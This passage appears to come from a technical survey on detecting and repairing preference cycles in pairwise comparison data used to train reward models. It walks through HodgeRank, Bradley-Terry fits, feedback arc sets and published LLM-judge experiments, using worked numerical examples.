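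Jiang and colleagues decide which parts of the ranking to trust by dividing a triangle's curl by three times the score difference of one of its pairs. If the absolute value of this ratio is above 1, the loop contributes more to that pair's preference than the scores do. In the triangle A, B, C, the ratios are 3.3 for A and B, 3.3 for B and C, and 1.7 for A and C. No ratio exceeds 1 in any other triangle, so the results cast doubt on the order of A, B and C but not on D's last place.

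Fitting Bradley-Terry to the same win rates, with every pair compared equally often, gives scores of about 0.74, 0.48, 0.14 and −1.35. The order is the same as under least squares, but the gaps are smaller. Least squares matches each response's total log-odds, while Bradley-Terry matches its total wins. A 95% win counts three times as much as a 73% win in log-odds, but only 1.3 times as much in wins, so A's big win over D helps A less under Bradley-Terry. Both fits predict the wrong winner for the narrowest comparison in the cycle. Bradley-Terry gives A a 65% chance of beating C and least squares gives it 73%, but A wins 27% of the time.

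### Small loops and loops round gaps

If raters compared every pair, loops of three account for the whole remainder. If some pairs are missing, part of the remainder may come from longer loops that can't be split into loops of three. In the earlier loop of four, from A to B to C to D and back to A, each win has log-odds of 1, and raters never compared A with C or B with D. The best-fitting scores are all zero, so the data are entirely cyclic, but there is no triangle on which to measure a curl. Jiang and colleagues call this part of the remainder harmonic.

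A harmonic part is a reason to collect the missing comparisons. Once raters compare A with C, the loop of four splits into two triangles and the harmonic part becomes curl, whatever the raters decide. Their answer shows where the inconsistency lies. If A beats C with log-odds of 2, the triangle A, B, C is consistent and all the inconsistency is in A, C, D. If A and C tie, both triangles have a curl of 2.

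With four responses, it is simplest to compare all six pairs. For larger sets, *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2017) proposes choosing each new pair to make the comparison graph as well connected as possible. In simulations with 16 items, this method closed the gaps in the graph with fewer comparisons than random sampling and produced rankings closer to the true one.

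Jiang and colleagues suggest that a large curl with a small harmonic part means the ranking is reliable on a coarse scale but not on a fine one. For example, diners' combined preferences might form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all diners prefer the second group to the first. This reading is plausible if raters mostly compared similar items, but the check on individual pairs is safer. The reading fails if raters compared every pair, because the harmonic part is then always zero, even when a cycle joins responses at opposite ends of the ranking.

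They apply that check to six films from Netflix's ratings data, using only pairs of ratings that the same customer gave in the same month. Only two values exceeded 1, at 3.6 and 4.1, and both concerned the order of *Witness* and *October Sky*. Different ways of measuring preference strength also put these two films in different orders. The cyclic share was 30% when they counted only which film a customer rated higher, and 77% when they averaged the differences in stars. They report 115% for ratios of star ratings, which is impossible under their definition because the remainder of a least-squares fit cannot be larger than the data.

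### The scores depend on which pairs raters compared

In the balanced cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, equal numbers of judgments give three equal scores. Suppose instead that raters make 900 judgments on A against B and only 90 on each of the other pairs, with the same win rates. Weighted least squares now gives A a score of 0.30, C a score of 0 and B a score of −0.30. The win rates still don't favor A, since each response beats one of the other two and loses to the other by the same margin.

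Bradley-Terry gives nearly the same scores, 0.29, 0 and −0.29, and the win counts show why:

| Pair | Wins in the data | After reversing 15 wins round the loop |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 600–300 | 585–315 |
| B against C | 60–30 | 45–45 |
| C against A | 60–30 | 45–45 |

Both columns have the same win totals and therefore the same Bradley-Terry scores, but the second no longer contains the cycle. It has a large surplus of wins for A over B and two ties, which puts A first, C second and B last. If raters had compared B and C most often instead, the order would have been B, A, C, so the choice of which pair to oversample determines which response ranks first.

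The fitted model predicts that A beats C and C beats B, both contrary to the majorities. Training a language model on these scores with a penalty strength β of 0.1 would make A about 350 times as likely relative to B as it was in the reference model, because their scores differ by 0.59.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that, in general, the expected Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of the errors on individual pairs, where each pair's weight is how often it appears in the data. Each error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and predicted win rates, which is zero only if the two agree. If Bradley-Terry holds, one set of scores brings every error to zero, and the weights make no difference given enough data. Otherwise, some errors must remain, and the weights determine which pairs have them.

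They also tested what the fit recovers when the data contain cycles. They generated synthetic data that obeyed Bradley-Terry, with 16 responses in each of 16 contexts, then made a second version by shifting wins around randomly chosen triangles of responses without changing any response's total. They trained small neural networks on both versions. With 131,072 comparisons, the networks came about as close to the original scores with the cycles (a typical error of 0.07) as without them (0.10). But the win rates predicted by the networks trained on cyclic data were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for those trained on data without cycles. More data of this kind makes the scores more stable, which can easily be mistaken for evidence that they are right.

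Even when Bradley-Terry holds, the choice of pairs affects how quickly training finds the scores. According to Pukdee and colleagues, the speed depends on the size of the true score differences and on connectivity, which measures how well the compared pairs constrain the scores of all the responses. When each response has its own free score, connectivity is an eigenvalue of the matrix in the least-squares equations. Collecting ten judgments on A against B for every one on each other pair cuts connectivity to a quarter of what it would be if the same number of judgments were spread evenly.

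To see whether this matters on real data, they trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, one of the four. The model trained on UltraFeedback did best, with 82% accuracy. The one trained on SHP, a collection of Reddit preferences with the highest connectivity to the test set, reached 78%, while two datasets with low connectivity gave 74% and 75%. Four datasets are too few to establish a relationship between connectivity and accuracy, and the test labels came from another reward model, so the experiment could not show what happens on cyclic preferences.

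Weighting every compared pair equally, however many judgments it has, restores the three-way tie in the balanced cycle. In reward model training, this means dividing each judgment's loss by the number of judgments on its pair. This adds noise, because a pair with three judgments then counts as much as one with three hundred.

Equal weights do not help when some pairs were never compared or when the set contains near-duplicates. If the data lack C against A, the balanced cycle is reduced to A over B and B over C, which the order A, B, C fits with no remainder. If a copy of B is added to the balanced cycle, A usually beats two responses and loses to only one, so it ranks first, while C now usually loses to two and ranks last. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes the same weakness in Elo, the chess rating system built on the Bradley-Terry formula, where prediction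 errors can rise quickly as clones are added. Several responses sampled from one language model may well include such near-duplicates.

With some collection methods, the number of judgments each pair receives depends on earlier answers. One of the strategies that Xu and colleagues tested in 2017 picks the pair expected to be most informative, which sent most of the judgments to close pairs. This is efficient if true scores exist. In a cycle, however, early, noisy results influence which pair gets the extra judgments, and therefore which response ranks first.

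### Choosing the strengths and the weights

The cyclic share also depends on how one turns win rates into flows. For the four-response example, four common choices give the following results:

| Strength of a win | An 88% win counts as | Scores of A, B, C, D | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2 | 1, 0.5, 0, −1.5 | 39% |
| Angular transform | 0.87 | 0.38, 0.22, 0.02, −0.62 | 42% |
| Margin (win rate minus loss rate) | 0.76 | 0.30, 0.19, 0.04, −0.53 | 45% |
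| Direction only | 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, −0.75 | 50% |

The preferences are the same in every row, so cyclic shares are comparable only between datasets measured on the same scale. A lower share is not a reason to prefer one scale to another. This is a problem for the Netflix comparison, in which Jiang and colleagues judge the best ranking partly by its low cyclic share.

Log-odds are the natural choice when the next step is to fit a reward model, because their cyclic part is zero exactly when Bradley-Terry can reproduce all the win rates. Margins can have a nonzero cyclic part even when Bradley-Terry fits perfectly. For example, if A beats B and B beats C with log-odds of 2 each, and A beats C with log-odds of 4, the cyclic part accounts for 5% of the sum of squared margins.

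Log-odds become infinite when a result is unanimous. The usual remedy is to add half a win to each side, so that three wins out of three give ln(3.5/0.5), or 1.9, and ten out of ten give 3.0. The amount added has a large effect when there are few judgments. With a single judgment, adding half a win gives log-odds of 1.1, while adding a tenth of a win gives 2.4. The angular transform, which takes the arcsine of the margin, needs no such adjustment because it never exceeds 1.57. It also makes pairs with the same number of judgments about equally precise, whatever their win rates.

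Estimated log-odds are less precise for lopsided pairs, which suggests different weights. The variance of the estimate is about 1/[m p(1 − p)], where m is the number of judgments and p the win rate, so the statistically efficient weight is m p(1 − p). In the example, this gives C's narrow win over A more than four times the weight of A's win over D. The scores become 0.53, 0.50, 0.20 and −1.23, with A barely ahead of B. Jiang and colleagues leave the choice of weights open and mention that they could also reflect prior knowledge of which comparisons matter most.

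### Finding outlying comparisons

Least squares spreads an inconsistency over many pairs, so one bad comparison leaves residuals on several good ones. A sparse solution is more useful for finding a few comparisons that explain most of the cyclic part. Xu and colleagues assume that the remainder consists of ordinary noise and a few much larger outliers. They choose corrections to the comparisons that minimize the remaining cyclic part plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the corrections' absolute values. This penalty, known as the LASSO, sets most corrections to exactly zero.

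In the four-response example, lowering λ from a high value first corrects the comparison between C and A. Changing that comparison alone, from log-odds of 1 for C to 3 for A, would reduce the cyclic total from 9 to 1. The best possible change to A against B alone, or to B against C alone, would reduce it only to 4.5.

The evidence against C's win over A comes partly from comparisons with D. A beats D with log-odds of 3 and C beats D with log-odds of 1, which suggests that A is ahead of C by 2. Without D, the remainder would be 5/3 on each of the three comparisons, and the method could not single one out. Locating an outlier therefore requires at least four responses, and more if other comparisons may also be wrong.

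Jiang and colleagues describe a related approach that minimizes the sum of the absolute remainders instead of the sum of their squares. In the example, this approach gives A, B, C and D scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. These scores match the three comparisons with D exactly and leave remainders of 1, 1 and 3 on the cycle, with the largest again on C over A.

An outlier in this sense is a comparison that disagrees with what the others imply. It could be a careless click, a pair that raters judged by a different criterion, or one side of a genuine Condorcet cycle. Xu and colleagues assume that the cyclic part is mainly noise and outliers, whereas Jiang and colleagues regard a large cyclic part as integral to the data.

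### Separating position bias and disagreement

The 2017 version also keeps individual judgments separate instead of averaging them first, which adds two more components, one of which is position bias. Suppose a judge sees each pair in both orders, and the flow is positive when the judge picks the response shown first. The average of the two flows measures the bias, and half their difference measures the preference. The judge in the earlier example picks A 90% of the time when A comes first but only 30% of the time when B does. The log-odds in favor of the first response are 2.2 in one order and 0.85 in the other, so the bias is 1.5 and the preference for A is 0.7, equivalent to a 66% win rate. A judge that always picked the first response would have a large bias but no preference, and would add nothing to the cyclic part.

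Even when each rater saw a pair in only one order, one can still estimate a constant for each rater that measures a general lean towards the first response. Xu and colleagues treat a large constant as a sign of carelessness. For a language-model judge, it may instead reflect a fixed bias, which subtracting the constant can remove if the bias is equally strong on every pair.

The other addition is disagreement within a pair, where some judgments favor one response and some the other. If every judgment in the four-response example counts as plus or minus 1, this disagreement makes up about 50% of the total, the scores 27% and the loops 22%. The 45% cyclic share for margins describes the same loops as the 22%, but it is larger because it leaves out the disagreement within pairs.

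### What a large cyclic part can mean

Sampling noise also produces a cyclic part. It would add about 1 to the example's cyclic total of 9 with 30 judgments on each pair, and about 3 with 10. If raters are indifferent between all n responses, the data contain only noise, and on average (n − 2)/n of it is cyclic, which is half for four responses and 80% for ten. A high cyclic share on a prompt whose answers are equally good may therefore reflect only noise, and shares from sets of different sizes are not comparable.

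The decomposition does not include a significance test. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) develops a family of tests for cyclic departures from scores. These tests detect such departures considerably more often than the classical test, which counts circular triads. The simulation from the previous section also works if the cyclic total replaces the triad count.

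*The Network HHD* (Strang, Abbott and Thomas, 2020) covers the case where results depend on the competitors' traits. If the traits are independent draws from one distribution, the relative size of the cyclic part depends on the correlation ρ between how well A does against B and how well A does against C. With n competitors, the expected cyclic total is (n − 2)(1 − 2ρ)/n of the expected overall total. When ρ is one half, a response is equally strong against every rival, and the cyclic part disappears. When ρ is zero, how well a response does against one rival is uncorrelated with how well it does against another, and the cyclic share is as high as under pure noise.

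When the cyclic part is large, the scores can contradict the majorities even when the majorities form no cycle. Suppose C beats both A and B 55% of the time, and A beats B 99% of the time. The majorities give the order C, A, B, but a third of the squared log-odds are cyclic. Both least squares and Bradley-Terry put A first, because its large margin over B outweighs C's two narrow wins. With equal comparison counts, least squares guarantees only that a response that beats all the others ranks above one that loses to all of them. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) prove in *On the Limitations of Elo* that Elo scores miss the transitive order even in some elementary games. It therefore makes sense to find cycles with Tarjan's algorithm first, then measure them with the decomposition.

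Data with one judgment per pair have a related problem. Every flow is then plus or minus the same number, so even when the judgments consistently rank A over B over C, A's lead over C is no larger than its lead over B. If that number is 1, each consistent triangle has a curl of 1 and each circular triad has a curl of 3. Even with no cycles, the cyclic share is 17% for four responses and approaches a third as the number of responses grows. Pokharel and colleagues describe the coefficient of consistency as a one-number summary of curl, which is right in that each determines the other for such data. But their claim that a coefficient near 1 means negligible curl is true only after subtracting this baseline.

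The method needs several comparisons per prompt, because with one pair the cyclic share is always zero. If the comparisons connect all the responses, the number of independent loops is the number of compared pairs minus the number of responses, plus one. Comparing every pair gives one loop for three responses and three loops for four.

The size of a loop does not show what caused it. In simulations for *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), pooling annotators whose scores differed in a cyclic way produced win rates that Bradley-Terry could not fit. The decomposition would return the same scores and the same remainder if one person with cyclic preferences had produced those win rates. A standard reward model keeps only the scores, while *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds both the scores and the remainder into a learned model.

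## Discarding, down-weighting and re-asking inconsistent comparisons

Someone who finds a cycle can ask the raters again, give the doubtful comparisons less weight, delete or reverse the fewest comparisons needed to break the cycle, or drop the whole prompt. They can also leave the data unchanged, because the Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, so its ranking cannot contain a cycle.

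In the four-response example, raters preferred C to A 73% of the time, so A should win 27% of their comparisons. Fitting Bradley-Terry after each repair, with equal numbers of judgments on the remaining pairs, gives these predictions:

| Treatment of C's win over A | Predicted chance that A beats C |
|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 65% |
| Record it as a tie | 77% |
| Give it half weight | 78% |
| Reverse it, so that A wins 73% | 88% |
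| Delete it | 96% |

Every repair moves A's predicted chance of beating C further from the raters' 27%, but improves the other two predictions. Deletion raises A's predicted chance of beating B from 56% to 85% and B's chance of beating C from 58% to 82%, both closer to the raters' 88%. A repair is worthwhile only if C's win over A was an error.

Deleting a comparison has a larger effect here than reversing it. A reversed 73% win is still evidence that A and C are fairly close. Without that comparison, the model estimates the gap from A's lead over B and B's lead over C. The drawback of reversal is that it adds judgments no rater made.

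### Asking again

Asking again is the only repair that adds information, and it works well when random errors caused the cycle. But it can hide a real cycle if new votes replace the old ones and the asking stops as soon as the loop disappears. With the example's win rates, a fresh vote on each pair of A, B and C produces no loop 43% of the time, so this real cycle would disappear within three rounds 81% of the time. It is better to decide the number of new judgments in advance. Only the new judgments count when testing whether the cycle is real, but the reward model can train on both old and new.

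Re-asking only the comparisons in cycles also misses most errors. For the earlier rater who gets a fifth of all pairs wrong, 49% of triples contain at least one error, but only 16% form a cycle. Some of the new judgments should therefore go to pairs that look consistent.

### Giving doubtful comparisons less weight

One way to reduce a comparison's influence is to multiply its loss by a number below 1. Another is to replace the verdict with a graded label z between 0 and 1, which makes the loss

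−z log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − z) log σ(r(B) − r(A)).

A label of 1 means A won, and 0.5 means a tie. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) proposes training on such labels and points out that the common practice of discarding ties wastes data.

Down-weighting a comparison and giving it a graded label suit different problems. As the comparison's weight falls to zero, the model relies on the other pairs, and in the example its prediction for A against C rises to 96%. A label of 0.5 at full weight pulls the two scores together and keeps the prediction at 77%. If raters found A and C hard to separate, a graded label preserves that evidence that the responses are close. Low weight makes more sense for a careless rater's judgment, which is weak evidence of how the responses compare.

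### The fewest comparisons to delete

A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves a preference graph without cycles. A minimum feedback arc set is the smallest such set. In the example, removing any one of the three arrows on the cycle is enough, so there are three minimum sets:

| Deleted arrow | Resulting order | Log-odds deleted |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C, D | 1 |
| A over B | B, C, A, D | 2 |
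| B over C | C, A, B, D | 2 |

An unweighted method scores these options equally. A method that minimizes the total strength of the deleted arrows deletes the arrow for C over A.

Suppose deleting a set of arrows removes every cycle, and putting any one of them back would complete a cycle. The remaining arrows then still rank the two responses in each deleted comparison, but in the opposite order. For example, after C over A is deleted, the path from A to B to C still puts A above C. Reversing the arrows in such a set therefore gives the same order as deleting them.

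For any ranking, the arrows that contradict it form a feedback arc set. Finding the minimum set therefore means finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest arrows, or the least total weight. Ten responses have 3.6 million possible rankings. The problem is NP-hard even when every pair has a winner, so no known method always finds the minimum in time that grows only as a power of the number of responses.

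However, finding an exact answer takes little compute for the small sets of responses in preference data. One method finds the best order for every subset of responses, starting with the smallest. It tries each member of the subset in last place and adds the weight of that member's wins over the others to the best total already found for those others. Ten responses have only 1,024 subsets, and twenty have about a million. The search can also run separately on each strongly connected component, so in the example only A, B and C need one.

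The Kemeny ranking is the order that contradicts the fewest individual judgments. With 100 judgments on each pair in the example, the order A, B, C, D contradicts 141 of the 600 judgments, while the other two orders in the table contradict 171 each. Finding the Kemeny ranking is the same as finding the minimum feedback arc set when each arrow's weight is its winner's margin in votes.

If a true ranking exists and every judgment has the same chance of being wrong, the Kemeny ranking is also the most likely one, because each contradicted judgment lowers the likelihood by the same factor. Under Bradley-Terry, errors are more common on close pairs, so the two methods can disagree. In the earlier example, C beats both A and B 55% of the time, and A beats B 99% of the time. Bradley-Terry puts A first, but the Kemeny order is C, A, B.

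### Eades's greedy method

Both of the main studies of cycle removal use a fast approximation that Peter Eades, Xuemin Lin and William Smyth published in 1993. It builds a ranking from both ends:

1. If a response beats none of the others still in the graph, put it in the lowest free place and remove it from the graph. Repeat until no such response is left.
2. If none of the others still in the graph beats a response, put it in the highest free place and remove it. Repeat in the same way.
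3. If responses remain, take the one with the most wins minus losses against the others still in the graph. Put it in the highest free place, remove it, and return to step 1.
4. When the ranking is complete, delete every arrow that contradicts it.

In the example, D goes last. A, B and C then have one win and one loss each, so the choice in step 3 depends on how the program breaks ties. If the program takes A, the order is A, B, C, D and the method deletes the arrow from C to A. If the program takes B or C, the method deletes one of the stronger arrows. Using log-odds instead of counts gives A a total of 2 − 1 = 1, B a total of 0 and C a total of −1, so A goes first. Hu and colleagues define the problem with weights, but their pseudocode for this method counts arrows.

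The method can also delete more judgments than necessary. Suppose the true order of four responses is W, X, Y, Z and the only wrong judgment is Z over W. Deleting that judgment would remove every cycle. But W and X both have two wins and one loss, and if the program breaks ties by picking X and then Y, it ends with the order X, Y, Z, W. It then deletes W's correct wins over X and Y and keeps the error. For sets this small, there is little reason to avoid an exact search.

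### The hazard of a perfect clean-up

A dataset with one label per pair and no cycles has no finite Bradley-Terry fit. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that unique, finite best-fitting scores exist exactly when, for every division of the responses into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) expresses this condition as a graph with an arrow between two responses for each one that has beaten the other at least once, even if it lost most of their comparisons. The scores exist only if the graph is strongly connected, meaning that a path of arrows leads from every response to every other. A graph without cycles never is, because it always contains a response that has never lost. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that it is not enough for comparisons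 to link all the responses.

For example, suppose all six labels agree with the order A, B, C, D. Scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 give an average loss of 0.21. Doubling the scores reduces it to 0.07, and multiplying them by five reduces it to 0.003. Scaling the scores up always lowers the loss because no label contradicts the order. If A beats B in nine of ten comparisons, the best-fitting gap between their scores is about 2.2, but if A wins all ten, any sufficiently large gap fits almost equally well.

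Real reward models share parameters across prompts and train for a limited time, so their scores stay finite. But the size of the gaps between scores then depends on the training settings rather than the raters. For a single pair with one label and a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared scores, the gap is 1.6 when λ is 0.1 and 3.4 when λ is 0.01. Training the language model with β = 1 then multiplies the reference model's ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's by about 5 for the smaller gap and 29 for the larger.

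The solution is to collect repeated judgments and keep the minority votes. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) uses a simple sufficient condition under which scores are finite, namely that comparisons link all the responses and each compared pair has at least one win in each direction. With 100 judgments on each pair in the example, deleting all 100 between A and C leaves 68 judgments on the other pairs that contradict the ranking, and the scores stay finite. Deleting all 141 judgments that contradict the ranking leaves each pair with wins in only one direction, so the scores are no longer finite.

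With fewer judgments, deleting even one pair can leave a response with no losses and therefore no finite score. Most of A's losses are to C, so if each pair has ten judgments, deleting the A–C pair gives a 17% chance that A has no losses left.

Dropping every prompt that contains a cycle also makes the gaps between scores look larger than they are. In the earlier example of three responses with scores 0.5 apart and one vote per pair, dropping the triples that form cycles raises the better response's win rate from 62% to 65% between neighbors and from 73% to 79% between the top and bottom, which makes the gaps look about 30% larger. The rule can also discard a lot of data, since GPT-4o's judgments contained a cycle on 64% of the programming problems that Hu and colleagues used.

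### Editing or smoothing

Deletion and reversal edit individual comparisons, while Hodge decomposition finds scores that fit all of them as closely as possible. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, a forum post, compares the two approaches. Its editing method finds every complete ranking that can be reached from a preference graph with the fewest changes. The post proves that this is equivalent to removing each minimum feedback arc set and listing all the rankings that the remaining arrows allow. Its smoothing method applies HodgeRank to the arrows without using their strengths.

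| | Minimal editing | Hodge smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | NP-hard | Grows as the cube of the number of options |
| Result | Often several equally good rankings | One ranking, possibly with ties |
| Consistent subsets preserved, 5 options | 97% | 93% |
| Consistent subsets preserved, 7 options | 93% | 83% |
| If one group beats all of another, it stays above | Proved | Conjectured |

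A consistent subset here is a group of options whose arrows form a complete ranking that adding any other option would break. The percentages are averages over all possible graphs with five options and a random sample of those with seven.

The average number of equally good edits was 4.9 for four options and 36 for seven. These figures exaggerate the problem for preference data, because the post includes graphs with many missing comparisons. If every pair of four responses has a winner, 40 of the 64 possible graphs contain a cycle. Of these, 24 have a single best deletion and 16 have three, as in the example. The average number of equally good edits over all 64 graphs is 1.5.

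Without strengths, the two methods give much the same information about the example. Editing returns three rankings that disagree about A, B and C, and smoothing gives those three responses equal scores. With log-odds as strengths, both methods rank the responses A, B, C, D. Smoothing puts A ahead of C by 1, while deleting the comparison that prefers C to A and then fitting the scores by least squares puts A ahead by 3.

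Using strengths can also violate a property in the table. In the example where C has two narrow wins, smoothing ranks A above C, but minimal editing keeps C first because there is no cycle to repair. Editing therefore preserves clear majority orders, while smoothing keeps more of the evidence about how close the responses are.

### Deleting cycles during policy training

Liu and colleagues, in *Voting with the Graph*, delete some of a judge's comparisons to clean the data while a language model is training. Their noise model assumes that each judgment independently agrees with the true ranking with probability p. If a judgment wrongly orders two responses d places apart, each of the d − 1 responses between them completes a cycle with probability p². A correct judgment can be on a cycle only if another judgment is wrong, so with n responses it is on at most about (n − 2)p(1 − p) three-response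 cycles on average. For errors that span most of the ranking, a wrong judgment is therefore on roughly p/(1 − p) times as many of these cycles as a correct one, or four times as many when p is 80%.

This advantage disappears for neighbors, contrary to the claim that it holds at any distance. Because no response lies between two neighbors, the expected number of three-response cycles containing the judgment on them is (n − 2)p(1 − p) whether that judgment is right or wrong. Errors are also harder to locate in small sets. If one of the six judgments on four responses is wrong, three of the six possible errors produce no cycle. Two produce a single circular triad, and deleting any of its three judgments would break it. Only an error between the top and bottom responses leaves a single judgment whose deletion removes every cycle.

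In simulations with 8 to 12 responses and p between 70% and 90%, 85.2% of the arrows that the greedy method removed were errors, compared with 20.1% of all arrows. The figure was 76.3% for 8 responses and 91.6% for 12. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues give a range of 50–70%. The simulations assume that errors are random, so they show how well the method finds random errors, but not whether such errors cause a real judge's cycles.

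They then used the method to train Qwen3-14B on 1,000 user queries, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. Each response's reward was its wins minus its losses in the cleaned graph, which they standardized within each prompt. In the four-response example, A, B and C would each have a total of 1 before cleaning and D would have −3. Deleting C over A changes the totals to 2, 1, 0 and −3. The scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, were as follows, with the standard deviation over five training runs:

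| Treatment of cycles | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Deletion with the greedy method | 52.9 ± 1.1 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| No repair | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Random removal | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Reversal | 51.0 ± 1.0 |

Deletion's lead of 1.3 over no repair is about two standard errors, which is not quite significant at the 5% level with so few runs. Another reason for caution is that the 0.9 difference between HodgeRank and no repair is probably mostly noise. The method without repair uses each response's win rate as its reward. If every pair has a winner, HodgeRank scores and win rates both depend only on the number of wins, so the standardized rewards are identical. Only ties can make them differ, and the judges in the paper's cycle measurements declared ties on about 8% of pairs.

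Deleting inconsistent comparisons scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than no repair under each of four judge prompts, so a small gain is plausible. But deletion's own score differed by 1.1 points (52.9 and 51.8) between two comparisons that used the same prompt.

These rewards trained the language model directly, without a reward model in between, so the experiment doesn't show what deletion would do to a reward model. It also avoids the hazard that Ford's condition describes, because standardized win totals cannot grow without limit. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B against an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and it scored 50.0, compared with 52.5 when trained with their method. That comparison changes both the source of the preferences and the treatment of cycles.

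### Combining judges or removing cycles

Hu and colleagues add up the preference graphs of several judges and then remove the remaining cycles with the greedy method. In their main experiment, Qwen2-72B wrote ten answers to each question in five benchmarks, and three small models chose the best answer. They report the average score of the chosen answers:

| Judges | Cycles left in | Cycles removed |
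|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.0 | 53.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| All three combined | 54.9 | 56.1 |

Choosing an answer at random scored 51.3. Combining the judges added 2.1 points to the best single judge's score, and removing cycles added another 1.2. On the 164 programming problems, removing cycles from the combined graph gave about two more correct answers. Hu and colleagues ran each experiment three times but report only averages, so it is hard to know how much of this gain is due to chance.

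The comparison may also favor cycle removal. The method ranks a response by how many others are reachable from it along the arrows, and breaks ties by label order. Every response on a cycle can reach the same others, so if the version without cycle removal uses this rule, it chooses among them arbitrarily. In the four-response example, A, B and C would tie. Ranking by net votes might recover some of the gain without deleting anything.

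In a second experiment, four larger judges ranked 30 language models. The average correlation with the reference ranking, multiplied by 100, was 69.7 for the best single judge, 70.7 for all four combined and 72.5 after cycle removal. Here, removing cycles helped more than adding three weaker judges to the best one. But single judges averaged only 64.1, so combining judges still helps when one doesn't know in advance which is best.

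Better judges made a larger difference. Replacing the three small judges in the first experiment with larger ones raised the average from 56.1 to 60.9, mostly because of one benchmark. Weighting the small judges by their accuracy raised it only to 56.2, because their accuracies were similar. Hu and colleagues also tried comparing only half of the pairs, choosing some at random and the rest where the current ranking was least certain. This scored 54.9, so comparing every pair raised the average about as much as removing cycles did.

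They conclude from the improvements that most cycles are noise. But the method has to break cycles to choose one answer, and its choices could improve on average even if some cycles are real and others are noise. Their theorem doesn't settle this either, because it shows only that enough judges will recover the true order if one exists and the judges' errors are independent. With four fully ranked responses and a 20% error rate, its bound gives no guarantee with fewer than 56 judges.

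### Training on repaired and unrepaired data

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of repaired training data in *ELSPR*, where they trained judges that compare two answers at a time. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare answers from 14 language models in both orders. They then found the strongly connected components, ranked the answers in each by their wins, and kept only the verdicts that fitted the ranking, which removed about 20% of the data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on the original data, the cleaned data, and a random 80% of the original data, and tested each version on answers from seven other models.

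On average, 64.3% of answers were in inconsistent components for judges trained on the original data, compared with 50.5% for judges trained on the cleaned data. Removing data at random gave about the same results as removing none, so the improvement did not come from having less data. These percentages are much higher than the cycle rates in earlier sections, partly because Yu and colleagues draw arrows in both directions when a verdict changes with the order of the answers.

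Training on cleaned data made the judges considerably more consistent, but their agreement with human raters rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, which is about four of the roughly 650 test questions. Part of the gain in consistency may come from less position bias. Whenever the larger model changed its verdict with the order of the two answers, the cleaning removed at least one of the conflicting verdicts, whether or not the pair was on a cycle of three answers.

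A reward model that gives each response a single score never produces cycles, so repairing cycles in its training data cannot make its preferences more consistent. Repair could improve only its accuracy and the size of its score gaps. No published experiment appears to have trained the same single-score reward model on both repaired and unrepaired comparisons. Hu and colleagues used a reward model only to evaluate language models trained on the selected answers, and that experiment had no version with the cycles left in.

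A direct test would be to train one reward model on the original data, one on the data without the minimum feedback arc set, and one on the data with the same number of comparisons removed at random. The test judgments must come from uncleaned data, including pairs on cycles, or the model trained on cleaned data would have an unfair advantage. Measuring the accuracy of predicted win rates as well as predicted winners would show whether cleaning had inflated the reward gaps.

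### When the cycle was real

If the cycle reflects a disagreement between raters, deletion favors some raters over others. Suppose 40% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. A beats B with 65%, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 60%. Weighted deletion removes C over A, even though a majority of raters hold that preference, and leaves the largest group's ranking, A, B, C. This order agrees with each of the other two groups on only one of the three pairs.

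In cycles of this kind, the largest group always opposes the narrowest majority, so the same group wins every time. Across many prompts, the cleaned data could come to represent one group's views while appearing unusually consistent.

Deletion can remove a criterion in the same way. Zhang and colleagues built their cyclic datasets from separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. One response might beat a second on honesty, the second might beat a third on helpfulness, and the third might beat the first on truthfulness. Deleting an arrow from this cycle removes the comparison based on that criterion. If differences in honesty tend to be smaller than differences in helpfulness, a method that deletes the weakest arrow will mostly delete judgments about honesty.

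Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may filter out valid preferences when cycles are real. They suggest using several judges and looking for cycles that repeat the same pattern across prompts. A record of deletions makes such checks possible. Raters should produce random errors roughly in proportion to how many judgments they made and how often they contradict themselves. If a group supplied 30% of the judgments but 45% of 200 deleted ones, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. The same comparison works for criteria and for features of the winning response, such as its length.

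The most direct way to check deletions is to ask again about a sample of the deleted comparisons. In the simulation with a judge who is right 80% of the time, 86% of the deleted comparisons were errors, so about 29% of the new judgments should match the deleted ones. In the four-response example, 73% should match.

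## Splitting the data by rater, context or criterion

Splitting the data keeps every judgment and adds the variable that the pooled data left out, whereas deleting comparisons from a real cycle discards someone's preferences. In the three-group Condorcet cycle, each group's ranking is transitive, so three reward models, one per group, can fit every vote, as can a single model that takes the rater's group as an additional input.

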